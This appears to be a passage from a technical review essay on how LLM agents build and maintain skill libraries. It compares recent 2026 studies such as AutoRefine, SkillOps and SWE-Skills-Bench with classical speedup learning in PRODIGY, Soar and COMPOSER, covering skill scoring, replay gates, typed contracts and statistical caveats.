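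A larger comparison favoured text. Feng, Bijoy and colleagues (2026), in *Break It Down, Pass It On*, had eleven models write skills from their own work on three benchmarks, which covered everyday apps, office documents and data science. Each model wrote one skill per task or one per subtask, as either text or code. These are the average success rates:

| Skills written from | No skills | Text skills | Code skills |
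|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tasks | 22.1% | 20.9% | 18.0% |
| Subtasks | 24.8% | 26.7% | 25.3% |

Text did better than code at both levels, by 2.9 and 1.4 points. The library discarded functions that failed to load, but a function can load and still do the wrong thing. ASI's check was much stricter, which may explain why the two experiments disagree, although they also used different models and tasks. If the stricter check is the reason, code's main advantage is that it is easy to test, and an agent that skips the test loses that advantage. Text did not always lead. On the everyday apps, the strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did best with code skills from subtasks, at 77.5%, compared with 72.4% for text and 68.3% for no skills.

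### Keeping to a procedure or supplying facts

Jiang and colleagues made both skills and cleaned-up records from the same past runs, so their 528 matched comparisons also test whether the form of written experience matters. Agents succeeded 6.06 percentage points more often with a skill than with a record. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.76 to 11.36 points, so the true advantage could be very small.

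The skill did better than the record in 24 of the 36 combinations of agent, benchmark and mixture of successful and failed runs, worse in 11, and the same in one. Gemini did better with the record in five of the six mixtures on Terminal-Bench-Pro. When all the source runs had failed, the record did better in five of six cases, perhaps because a skill that summarizes failures contains more guesswork than the record of them.

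A language model then labelled how each skill had affected the run. It labelled 65.7% of cases *procedural anchoring*, meaning that the skill gave the agent a usable order of steps, a checklist or a plan for checking the work. Only 4.5% were labelled *knowledge injection*, meaning that the skill supplied domain knowledge the agent lacked. The changes in failure rates are consistent with these labels. Failures in setting up the software environment fell from 5.3% of runs without stored experience to 0.2% with skills, and wrong output formats fell from 7.4% to 3.2%. Errors in the algorithm itself fell only from 8.3% to 7.4%.

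These labels are uncertain. The same judge blamed a few failures on a misapplied or ignored skill when the agents had no skills, and facts can be hard to separate from steps, since an instruction like "install version 2 before version 3" is both. The skills also came from the agents' own runs on the same tasks, so they probably contained little that the agents couldn't have found themselves. Skills written by an expert might supply facts far more often.

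Even so, the result makes these skills look more like speedup learning than their ability to hold new facts would suggest. The agents already solved 59.1% of the tasks without help, and the skills mostly kept them to an approach that had worked before, much as a PRODIGY control rule did for a planner. But a good rule saved PRODIGY time because the planner could back up from a wrong choice and try another branch. An agent that breaks its software environment may never recover, so a good skill can keep it from failing the task.

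The route to a solution has to come from experience. On 26 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, Gemini succeeded 50.0% of the time without help, 47.7% with a short plan written only from the task's instructions, and 79.2% with a skill based on five successful runs. Just having a plan in the prompt did not help. Like a chunk, the skill contained the results of earlier problem solving.

### The same text in front of different models

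A written skill's effect depends on the model using it, whereas a chunk has the same effect in any Soar agent with the same facts and other rules.

Huang, Xu and colleagues tested this in *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (2026), which Li's survey calls Raw-Experience. Six models attempted tasks in five fields, including spreadsheets, programming and web search. Five of the models then each wrote skills for all six, basing each model's skills on that model's own runs. The skills lowered performance in a quarter of the 150 combinations of writer, model and field. On simulated household tasks, GPT-5.4 improved with skills from all five writers, by an average of 4.9 points, while four of the other five models did worse on average.

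In that experiment each model received skills based on its own runs, so both the skills and the models varied. Huang and colleagues therefore gave all six models the same two spreadsheet skills, both written by GPT-5.4-mini. The skill based on GPT-5.4's runs helped every model, with gains ranging from 1.8 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 9.5 for Qwen3.5-35B. The other skill, based on the runs of the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B, raised that model's own success rate by 3.2 points and lowered GPT-5.4's by 2.0. These two changes are small and may partly be chance, but the wide range of gains from the first skill also suggests that a skill's effect depends on the model using it.

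The run records suggest that one reason may be that advice a strong model can carry out is too ambitious for a weak one. After reading spreadsheet skills, GPT-5.4 calculated values in the way the checker expected and verified them more carefully. Some skills led Qwen3.5-9B to attempt elaborate procedures inside the workbook, which preserved the workbook's structure better but failed more often.

Being better at a task didn't make a model better at writing skills for it either. GPT-5.4 was the best of the six models at spreadsheets without help, yet the skills it wrote produced the smallest average gain there, 1.7 points. Skills written by the small model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite produced the largest, 5.9 points.

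In *SWE-Skills-Bench*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 98 public programming skills on ten tasks each, with four combinations of model and harness. They loaded each skill at the start of the run, so the agent could not overlook it. On average, the agents' work passed 76.6% of the checks without a skill and 76.9% with one. Four skills helped significantly and two did significant harm. At the usual 5% threshold, about five of 98 skills with no effect would appear significant by chance, so some of the six may be false positives.

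The largest effects are more convincing. A skill for the configuration library Viper raised the pass rate by 17.7 points, with gains in all four combinations. Without the skill, half of the runs never added the library that the task expected. A skill for asynchronous Python lowered the pass rate by 17.0 points, because agents copied its code templates even where the task's instructions explicitly required something else, such as putting a file in a particular place.

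Han and colleagues also ran one model, Kimi-K2.6, in two harnesses, and 40 of the 98 skills helped in one and hurt in the other. They conclude that a skill's usefulness depends on the set-up. That may well be true, but this figure is poor evidence for it, because most of the effects were close to zero, and if they had been pure noise, about half would have changed sign between harnesses.

The effect of a skill also depends on the task. *SkillEval* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the benefit of one unchanged spreadsheet skill differed by as much as 66.7 points between tasks. With only three runs per condition, this is a difference of two runs, so the exact size is uncertain.

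### Reading a chunk and reading a skill

Anyone who knows Soar's rule language can, in principle, read a chunk and work out exactly when it will fire. But chunks in the eight-puzzle averaged 34 conditions, and Dispatcher-Soar had over 100,000 chunks, too many for anyone to inspect by eye.

Written skills and short functions are much easier to read than chunks, but a function can hide assumptions in the other functions it calls. ASI's functions can call earlier functions, as Voyager's can. In the spreadsheet example, `export_clean` calls `remove_duplicates`. Suppose `remove_duplicates` was written for a mailing list, where two rows with the same customer name are duplicates. On the order list, it would delete every customer's second order, and nothing in the three lines of `export_clean` would reveal this. A chunk's flat list of conditions could be slow to match, but it put all the conditions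 in one place.

A reader who understands every line of a written skill may still not be able to predict its effect, because that also depends on the model using it. Huang and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.4 could predict this effect by showing it 151 pairs of skills, each pair written for the same model and the same kind of task, and asking which skill would work better. It chose correctly in 46.4% of pairs, about the same as chance. When the true difference was at least 5 points, it chose the better skill only 15.8% of the time.

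Huang and colleagues rewrote the same skill as a numbered list, a bulleted list, a checklist and plain prose, and found no significant difference for any of the six models, so layout can't explain why some skills worked better. In pairs where one skill worked much better than the other, the better one tended to name specific ways of failing, give concrete remedies and list risky actions to avoid. One such skill included advice to calculate values in advance for programs that don't evaluate spreadsheet formulas, while its weaker counterpart had only general advice such as "resolve the contract before coding".

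With these three criteria in its prompt, GPT-5.4 chose correctly in 73.8% of pairs. This probably overstates its accuracy on new skills, because the researchers derived the criteria from pairs in the same experiment. In a better test, they gave the criteria to the models that wrote the skills. The new skills beat the originals in all nine combinations tested, by an average of 1.55 points. A generic list of virtues, including clarity, completeness and tone, lowered performance by 0.59 points.

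Huang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as a stand-in for a human reader, whereas *SkillCT* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had three human annotators read 140 skills and score them from 0.1 to 1 on nine qualities. It compared their average scores with a full assessment that included running the skills with several models. The annotators gave the skills 0.55 for handling requests outside their scope, but the measured score was 0.92. They had marked skills down for not stating any limits, while the models often turned down unsuitable requests anyway. The annotators overestimated consistency between models, scoring it 0.85 against a measured 0.73.

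These averages show that the annotators were biased, but not whether they could tell a good skill from a bad one. The measure of consistency compared the models' plans and choice of tools, not their success. Automatic estimates based on the scores of similar skills had a correlation of only 0.25 with the measured consistency of new skills, compared with 0.67 for the handling of unsuitable requests.

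SkillEval had more success by feeding a skill's text to a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, and scoring qualities such as technical detail and awareness of failures from the model's internal state. Five of these scores each correlated at about 0.78 with how much the skill helped an agent based on GPT-5.5. But the test deliberately mixed good skills with defective ones, and the five correlations were almost identical, so the scores may mostly reflect one broad difference between sound and defective skills. That difference is easier to detect than the one between two plausible skills, which GPT-5.4 failed to detect.

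Feng and colleagues predicted a skill's usefulness without judging how well it was written. Their score uses embeddings to measure how closely a skill resembles at least one task, and multiplies this by how evenly its relevance is spread over many tasks. With whole-task skills, agents succeeded on 14.0% of tasks when they had retrieved the lowest-scoring skills and 24.5% when they had retrieved the highest-scoring ones. Agents also did better with only the higher-scoring half of a library than with only the lower-scoring half. The score takes little compute and helps find skills that suit the tasks at hand, but it doesn't measure whether their contents are correct. A skill that wrongly treats a 3D scan as if it were in millimetres would probably score about as well as one with the right unit.

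## Do the old remedies work on skill libraries?

GPT-5.4 often couldn't tell from the text of two skills which one would help an agent more, so developers need another way to decide what belongs in a library. Researchers in classical speedup learning measured how useful stored items were and deleted the bad ones, tested new items before accepting them, or restricted what an item could express. Developers of skill libraries have tried versions of all three methods.

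### Scoring skills and deleting the worst

PRODIGY discarded control rules that cost more than they saved, and Markovitch and Scott's system performed best after losing about 90% of its macros.

Qiu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRefine*, applied a similar idea to language-model agents. AutoRefine extracts skills and other reusable items from records of an agent's past runs, and its two published versions look after the library in quite different ways. The version of January 2026 gave each item a score:

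score = success rate × log(number of uses) × retrieval factor

The success rate is the share of uses in which the agent solved the task. The retrieval factor rises with the share of retrievals in which the agent then used the item. AutoRefine then deleted the lowest-scoring 20% of the library.

Suppose an agent has two skills, one for tidying output files and one for repairing damaged databases. The agent used each skill half the times it was retrieved, so the retrieval factor is the same for both and doesn't affect their ranking.

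| | Tidying files | Repairing databases |
|---|---|---|
| Retrievals | 100 | 20 |
| Uses | 50 | 10 |
| Tasks solved when used | 45 (90%) | 6 (60%) |
| Score before the retrieval factor | 0.90 × ln 50 = 3.52 | 0.60 × ln 10 = 1.38 |
| Tasks the agent would have solved without the skill | 46 | 1 |
| Effect of the skill | −1 task | +5 tasks |

The tidying skill scores two and a half times as high as the other skill, although the agent completed one fewer task with it and five more with the other. Using a skill on easy tasks raises its score because the score has no term for what would have happened without the skill.

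It also has no term for the tokens a skill uses. If the tidying skill adds 60,000 tokens to each run, its 50 uses add three million tokens, but its score stays the same. Minton's formula counted both the savings from a rule and the resources it used, and a rule with a negative total had to be removed. A fixed quota of 20% has no such cutoff. It deletes a fifth of the items even if they are all useful, and if 90% are useless, as in Markovitch and Scott's experiment, it takes about ten rounds to remove them.

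Maintenance helped in AutoRefine. Without it, the library grew to 4.5 times the size, utilization fell from 0.71 to 0.08, and the pass rate fell from 35.6% to 31.1%. The routine merged similar items as well as deleting items, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of deletion. Maintenance affected the library's size and utilization far more than the agent's pass rate, as one would expect if most of the surplus items were idle rather than harmful.

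Deletion helped PRODIGY because the planner had to test each useless rule repeatedly. Whether a useless skill does comparable harm depends on how the agent finds its skills. A coding agent that keeps every skill description in its prompt processes all of them at every call, so deleting one saves tokens immediately. The January version of AutoRefine typically put 20 retrieved items in the prompt, and items that were not retrieved added no tokens. In that design, deletion helps mainly by keeping poor items out of the search results. Deletion can also remove a skill that the agent needs only once a year, and no one may notice until the agent next needs it.

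### Giving one skill the credit

The score depends on knowing when the agent used a skill, which is harder to determine than it was in PRODIGY. There, a control rule either fired or didn't, and COMPOSER could calculate the rule's savings from the search trace.

In AutoRefine's January version, a language model read the record of each run and calculated what fraction of a skill's steps appeared among the agent's actions. The skill counted as used if that fraction was above 30%. In one example from the prompt, a workflow for measuring temperature had five steps, including going to a workshop and picking up a thermometer. The agent's actions matched four of them, for a score of 0.80.

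But an agent that has to measure a temperature will probably look for a thermometer even without the skill, so a match between its actions and the skill's advice doesn't show that the skill caused them. Matching can also miss a skill's influence. If a skill consists mainly of a warning not to treat a 3D scan as if it were in millimetres, an agent that heeds it leaves out a conversion, so the record contains few actions to match.

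A more reliable method is to run the same tasks with and without the item. Qiu and colleagues did this in August with whole groups of items on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an agent plans trips under constraints such as a budget or a type of room. One group consisted of nine short rules. The agent solved 145 of 180 tasks with the rules and 143 without them, but they were not all the same tasks. It solved 21 only with the rules and 19 others only without them.

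The rules may have caused some of those 40 changes, but others probably come from chance, since an agent can take a different route each time it attempts a task. Qiu and colleagues ran each condition once, so their data can't separate the two. They also tested nine rules together, and the effect of a single rule would be even harder to detect.

Detecting a skill's benefit takes many runs. Suppose a skill raises the success rate on relevant tasks from 50% to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance threshold, an experimenter needs about 385 runs with the skill and 385 without it. Runs in Liu and colleagues' experiment without irrelevant skills averaged 485,000 tokens. At that rate, the 770 runs would use about 370 million tokens and cost $370 at one dollar per million. A company might spend this on a skill it uses every day, but is unlikely to spend it on each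 of 1,000 skills.

Removing one skill at a time can also undervalue two skills that do the same job. If the agent uses either one when the other is missing, each will appear worthless, and an owner who deletes both will lose the benefit. PRODIGY's estimates had the opposite error, since they counted the same savings twice when two rules overlapped.

### From COMPOSER to the replay gate

In August 2026, Qiu and colleagues left pruning and merging out of AutoRefine and focused on what enters the library, as Gratch and DeJong had done with COMPOSER in 1992.

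COMPOSER's definition of utility belongs to the whole planner and not to a single rule. As Chaudhry and Holder give it:

utility(planner) = −Σ cost(planner, problem) × probability(problem)

The sum covers every problem the planner might face, so the planner with the lowest expected solving time has the highest utility. Suppose 80% of problems are easy and take 1 second, and 20% are hard and take 20 seconds. The expected time is 4.8 seconds. A rule that halves the time for hard problems but adds 0.2 seconds to each easy one lowers it to 2.96 seconds. But if only 1% of problems are hard, the same rule raises the expected time from 1.19 to 1.29 seconds. COMPOSER therefore needed enough sample problems to estimate both the rule's effect and how often each kind of problem occurred.

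This wasted time, because the planner matched the conditions of every candidate without benefiting from any of them. Gratch and DeJong (1992), in *An Analysis of Learning to Plan as a Search Problem*, acknowledge that COMPOSER's simplifications involve trade-offs between how efficiently it learns and how well the result works.

PALO, a system by Greiner and Jurisica from the same year, gave a stronger guarantee but required more work. It tried changes to the planner's control knowledge one after another and stopped when, with high probability, no further change would help much. The guarantee held only if the training problems were representative and the mix of problems didn't change later. PALO was also slower than COMPOSER to discard harmful candidate rules, so it had to evaluate more rules on each training problem.

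AutoRefine's August version puts each candidate item through two tests, called gates. The *contract gate* checks that the item works as its type requires. For example, a skill must run with the inputs it declares and reach an observable result. The *replay gate* then runs the agent on old cases with and without the candidate. Some are failures that the candidate is supposed to fix, and others are *preservation cases*, which the agent already handles correctly. The candidate enters the library only if it improves the total result on the failures and does not worsen the result on any preservation case.

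A candidate that fixes three failures but breaks one solved case is therefore rejected, even though the agent would solve two more cases overall with it. A test based on an average, such as COMPOSER's, would accept the candidate.

Qiu and colleagues measured what each part contributed on the 180 TravelPlanner tasks, with GPT-5.6-terra as the model:

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No stored items | 34.4% |
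| Without the replay gate | 64.4% |
| Replay gate without preservation cases | 70.0% |
| Without the contract gate | 75.0% |
| Full system | 80.6% |

Removing the replay gate lowered AutoRefine's score by 16.11 percentage points, more than any other change to how it builds or admits items. Most of that drop seems to come from losing the preservation cases, which check that a candidate doesn't break anything. They account for about 10.6 points, and the requirement that a candidate fix something accounts for about 5.6. Candidates evidently often improved results on one kind of trip and worsened them on another.

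Still, the ungated library took the agent from 34.4% to 64.4%, about two-thirds of the full gain, so most of the benefit on this benchmark came from extracting something useful rather than from the gates. These are also single runs, and Qiu and colleagues report no significance tests for the gates, although differences of 10 to 16 points are harder to attribute to chance than the two tasks gained from the nine rules.

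Other work also favours testing. Li's survey *Dynamic Agent Skills*, which covers 124 papers up to May, concludes that admission and repair repeatedly matter. It lists AutoRefine among systems that use a judge with a list of criteria as their check, but the replay gate in AutoRefine's August version uses the benchmark's own evaluator.

### How much can a handful of replays prove?

A classical planner solves a given problem in much the same way each time, so COMPOSER could measure the effect on each problem quite accurately, though it needed many problems because they differ. An agent's results also vary between attempts at the same task, but the replay gate can work with a single run of each case.

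Suppose a candidate has no effect. The gate tests it on five failures, which the agent solves 20% of the time by luck, and on five preservation cases, which it solves 90% of the time. Each case is run once with the old library and once with the new one. The candidate has a 34% chance of appearing to help on the failures and a 62% chance of showing no loss on the preservation cases, so it enters the library about 21% of the time.

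The same gate rejects good skills. If a candidate fixes every failure and has no effect on the five solved cases, there is still a 38% chance that at least one of the five fails by chance. With 20 preservation cases, the chance rises to 85%. Adding preservation cases therefore makes the gate stricter without making it more accurate. COMPOSER avoided this by requiring a chosen level of confidence in the average. The replay gate could do something similar by running each case several times and tolerating small differences.

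Testing a skill also requires a way to check the agent's results. A planner could check whether its plan reached the goal, and it needed only a clock to measure the benefit of a rule. TravelPlanner comes with a program that checks each itinerary, but someone who asks an agent for a market analysis usually has no such program. Qiu and colleagues describe CoEvoSkills (2026) as generating skills and a verifier that evolves with them. This provides a test where none existed, but if the same model writes both the skill and the test, both can rest on the same false assumption, as could happen with Voyager's critic and programmer.

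Admission tests also provide little evidence about tasks unlike the replayed ones, and PALO had the same difficulty when the mix of problems changed. AutoRefine did fairly well when the tasks changed. Qiu and colleagues built a library from each of five fields of work in SkillFlow, including finance and healthcare, froze the libraries, and tested each one in all five fields. The success rate rose in all 25 combinations, by an average of 14.2 points within the same field and 7.0 points in a different one.

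### What happens over a long series of tasks

Qiu and colleagues also let three systems learn from the same 180 trips and tested each library on separate trips after every 20. AgentFactory stores solutions as small programs that act as separate agents. SkillOpt keeps a single skill and rewrites it. These are the success rates at some of the checkpoints:

| Trips learned from | AgentFactory | SkillOpt | AutoRefine |
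|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.4% | 34.4% | 34.4% |
| 20 | 17% | 58% | 65% |
| 60 | 20% | 64% | 90% |
| 120 | 18% | 75% | 91% |
| 160 | 23% | 77% | 91% |
| 180 | 14% | 69% | 89% |

AgentFactory and AutoRefine each ended with 15 stored items, so library size can't explain the gap between them. Lack of use can't explain it either, because AgentFactory's use rate stayed between 79 and 93%. AgentFactory was failing with the items it used, and it would have done better with an empty library, as the planner did in BIN-WORLD.

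The comparison may understate how well AgentFactory works. In Qiu and colleagues' main experiment, which used different trips for learning, AgentFactory reached 43.3% on TravelPlanner, compared with 34.4% without stored items. A filter doesn't make every change safe. SkillOpt keeps edits that improve performance on held-out tasks, yet its final rewrite lowered the success rate from 77% to 69%.

A gate shifts work from using the library to building it. On a set of spreadsheet tasks, AutoRefine used 9.43 million tokens to build and test its library, compared with 3.34 million for SkillOpt, and took three times as long. It then solved 206 of 280 tasks, while SkillOpt solved 189, a statistically significant difference. That is 6.09 million more tokens for 17 more successes, or about 358,000 per additional success. At the same rate, 10,000 similar tasks would yield about 600 more successes, at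 roughly 10,000 tokens each. A gate thus makes sense for a library that many people will use for a long time, but much less sense for one used on only eight related tasks.

### Stopping early

If finding out which items are good takes so much work, a library's owner could store fewer of them. Holder and Chaudhry, in *Simple Selection of Utile Control Rules in Speedup Learning*, tried this on a program that answers queries by chaining rules. After each training problem, they kept every control rule it produced, without estimating the rule's value, and counted how many matches the program needed on a separate set of problems.

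In a domain for parsing sentences, the number of matches rose after the first training problem, fell to its lowest point after the fourth, and then climbed steadily. In an artificial domain based on family relationships, the lowest point came after the third problem. Early problems tended to produce rules for common goals, while later ones mostly added rules for patterns too rare to justify the extra matching.

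In the blocks world, this depended heavily on the tasks. The program learned all the rules it needed from the first problem when every problem asked for a tower of two blocks, and the matching work then stayed level. When the problems also included towers of three and four blocks, the rules for tall towers interfered with solving the problems about short towers.

Stopping learning early can't help if even the first learned rules are useless. Chaudhry and Holder built a domain with 24 rules in which only one rule fitted any given goal. The program had no choice to make, so from the start, learned advice about which rule to choose only added matching work. In a second domain, where 18 of the 24 rules had no competitor, learning never brought the work below its original level. Learning did bring it below that level in a third domain, where only six rules had no competitor.

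The method reduces training, but someone still has to find the lowest point. Holder and Chaudhry admit that it needs many test problems instead of many training problems. They had no theory to predict when to stop.

Skill libraries have the same difficulty. AutoRefine could have stopped after 60 trips and lost almost nothing, because its success rate stayed between 89 and 91% over the next 120. SkillOpt was still improving after 160, and AgentFactory would have done best with no learning at all. Nobody could have predicted these differences from the number of trips alone. A simple precaution is to save a copy of the library at each checkpoint so that its owner can return to an earlier version, which is easy with text files.

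### Restricting what a rule can say

Tambe and colleagues dealt with Soar chunks that were slow to match by restricting the language in which Soar represents knowledge, rather than by measuring each chunk. Their *unique attributes* restriction allows each attribute of an object only one value, so that every chunk would need only limited matching.

Without the restriction, a point in the grid task could have a "linked to" attribute with four values. Under the restriction, it might instead have four attributes, "north", "south", "east" and "west", each leading to a single point. A chunk for a path of five links then produces at most five partial matches instead of 1,364.

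The restriction makes chunks less general. The old chunk covered any path of five links, but the new one covers only a particular sequence, such as north, north, east, north, east. There are 4⁵ = 1,024 such sequences, and Soar would have to learn a separate chunk for each one it needed. The restriction therefore avoids rules that are slow to match but may produce too many rules. Soar later handled large numbers of rules well because of unlinking, so the restriction could still be worthwhile.

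Restricting the rule language worked because the language itself allowed the explosion in computation. If each attribute can have only one value, no rule can cause the explosion, and no test is needed to confirm this. Skill descriptions don't have this problem, since the computation needed to read one grows only in proportion to its length. The more serious faults in skills concern meaning, such as an assumption about units or dates, and restricting a skill's form only partly addresses them.

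AutoRefine's August version imposes a mild restriction of this kind. It stores each lesson as a rule for a single decision, a skill for a procedure that the agent carries out itself, or a subagent, which is a separate agent with its own working memory. It checks which of these types can hold everything the lesson needs and chooses the simplest. "Check the total against the budget" fits in a rule. Comparing every combination of hotels requires a running list of candidates, so AutoRefine makes it a subagent, which may not report success until it has checked them all. When Qiu and colleagues removed the check on types, the success rate fell by 15 points. They call the check a heuristic because a language model still proposes what the lesson needs and may leave something out.

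### Typed contracts in SkillOps

*SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) goes further and gives every skill a *typed contract*. The contract specifies the conditions for using the skill, the operation it performs, the type of output it produces, a check on that output, and known ways it can fail. One skill can follow another only if the output of the first suits the input of the second. Between tasks, SkillOps also merges duplicates in the library, restores missing parts and deletes skills of little use.

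With a library of 200 skills, SkillOps completed 79.5% of 185 tasks from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. The best competitor, a planner based on GPT-4o-mini, completed 70.6%. But a separate comparison suggests that much of this lead came from information about the task. When both systems received the same structured details, such as which object to move and where, both reached 79.5%. Without those details, SkillOps led 77.3% to 70.8%.

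The test of success was also narrow. Song and colleagues compared each plan with a recorded sequence of actions and required an exact match, so a different plan that would have worked counted as a failure.

In the fairest test of SkillOps as a remedy, Song and colleagues gave the cleaned library to seven other agents, without changing the agents, to see whether the maintenance itself helps. The gains were small, ranging from zero to 2.9 points. Agents that relied on simple search tended to gain more than those that used a language model or a graph for some of the filtering.

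Larger libraries produced more impressive figures. As the library grew from 200 to 2,000 skills and the share of damaged ones rose from 15 to 90%, SkillOps stayed at about 80%, while a search-based agent fell from 43.4% to 35.9%. However, Song and colleagues had only 229 real skills. They filled the larger libraries mostly with copies and deliberately damaged versions, which a program produced in six fixed ways. Four of the six show how closely the repairs fit the damage:

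| Fault | How the program created it | How SkillOps repairs it |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | Changed the skill's name and left its text alone | Merges skills with identical text |
| Missing check | Deleted the checklist | Copies the checklist from a matching skill |
| Missing files | Emptied the folders for scripts and references | Copies the files from a skill with identical text |
| Wrong output type | Replaced the type with an unsuitable one | Inserts a standard conversion |

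The other two faults are references to outdated software versions and tags that make a skill look too narrow, such as "q3-2025-only".

SkillOps finds identical texts by comparing *hashes*, short codes computed from the text. Changing a single comma normally changes the hash. Comparing hashes works well in the experiment because the program copied the text exactly and often left an intact copy in the library, from which SkillOps could restore the missing parts. But an agent that writes two skills for similar spreadsheets will use different words, file names and cell ranges, so the hashes won't match. And if the agent forgets to write a check, the library may not contain a copy of the skill that includes it.

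Even on these artificial libraries, the cleaning was incomplete. SkillOps reduced 2,000 skills to 749, more than three times the number of real ones. But it took under a second and at most nine calls to a language model, so there is little reason not to run something like it to find exact duplicates and missing files.

Song and colleagues also tested SkillOps with parts removed, but the results are hard to reconcile. The success rate was 71.9% without any maintenance between tasks, but 13.2% without the action that adds conversions, which is only one part of that maintenance. The likely explanation is that SkillOps also adds conversions while planning a task, and that the second test disabled them there too. If so, the 13.2% measures how much the planner depends on conversions, and is little evidence of the value of cleaning the library.

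How well contracts work for real skills depends largely on how much of the meaning they can capture. A contract might specify that one skill produces a sales table and the next accepts one. If the first writes dates with the month first and the second reads them with the day first, the types still match but the result is wrong. Someone could add the date order to the type, but only after realizing that it matters. Many of SkillFlow's models had trouble with that step, failing to recognize that a skill was wrong even after an automatic checker had reported the error.
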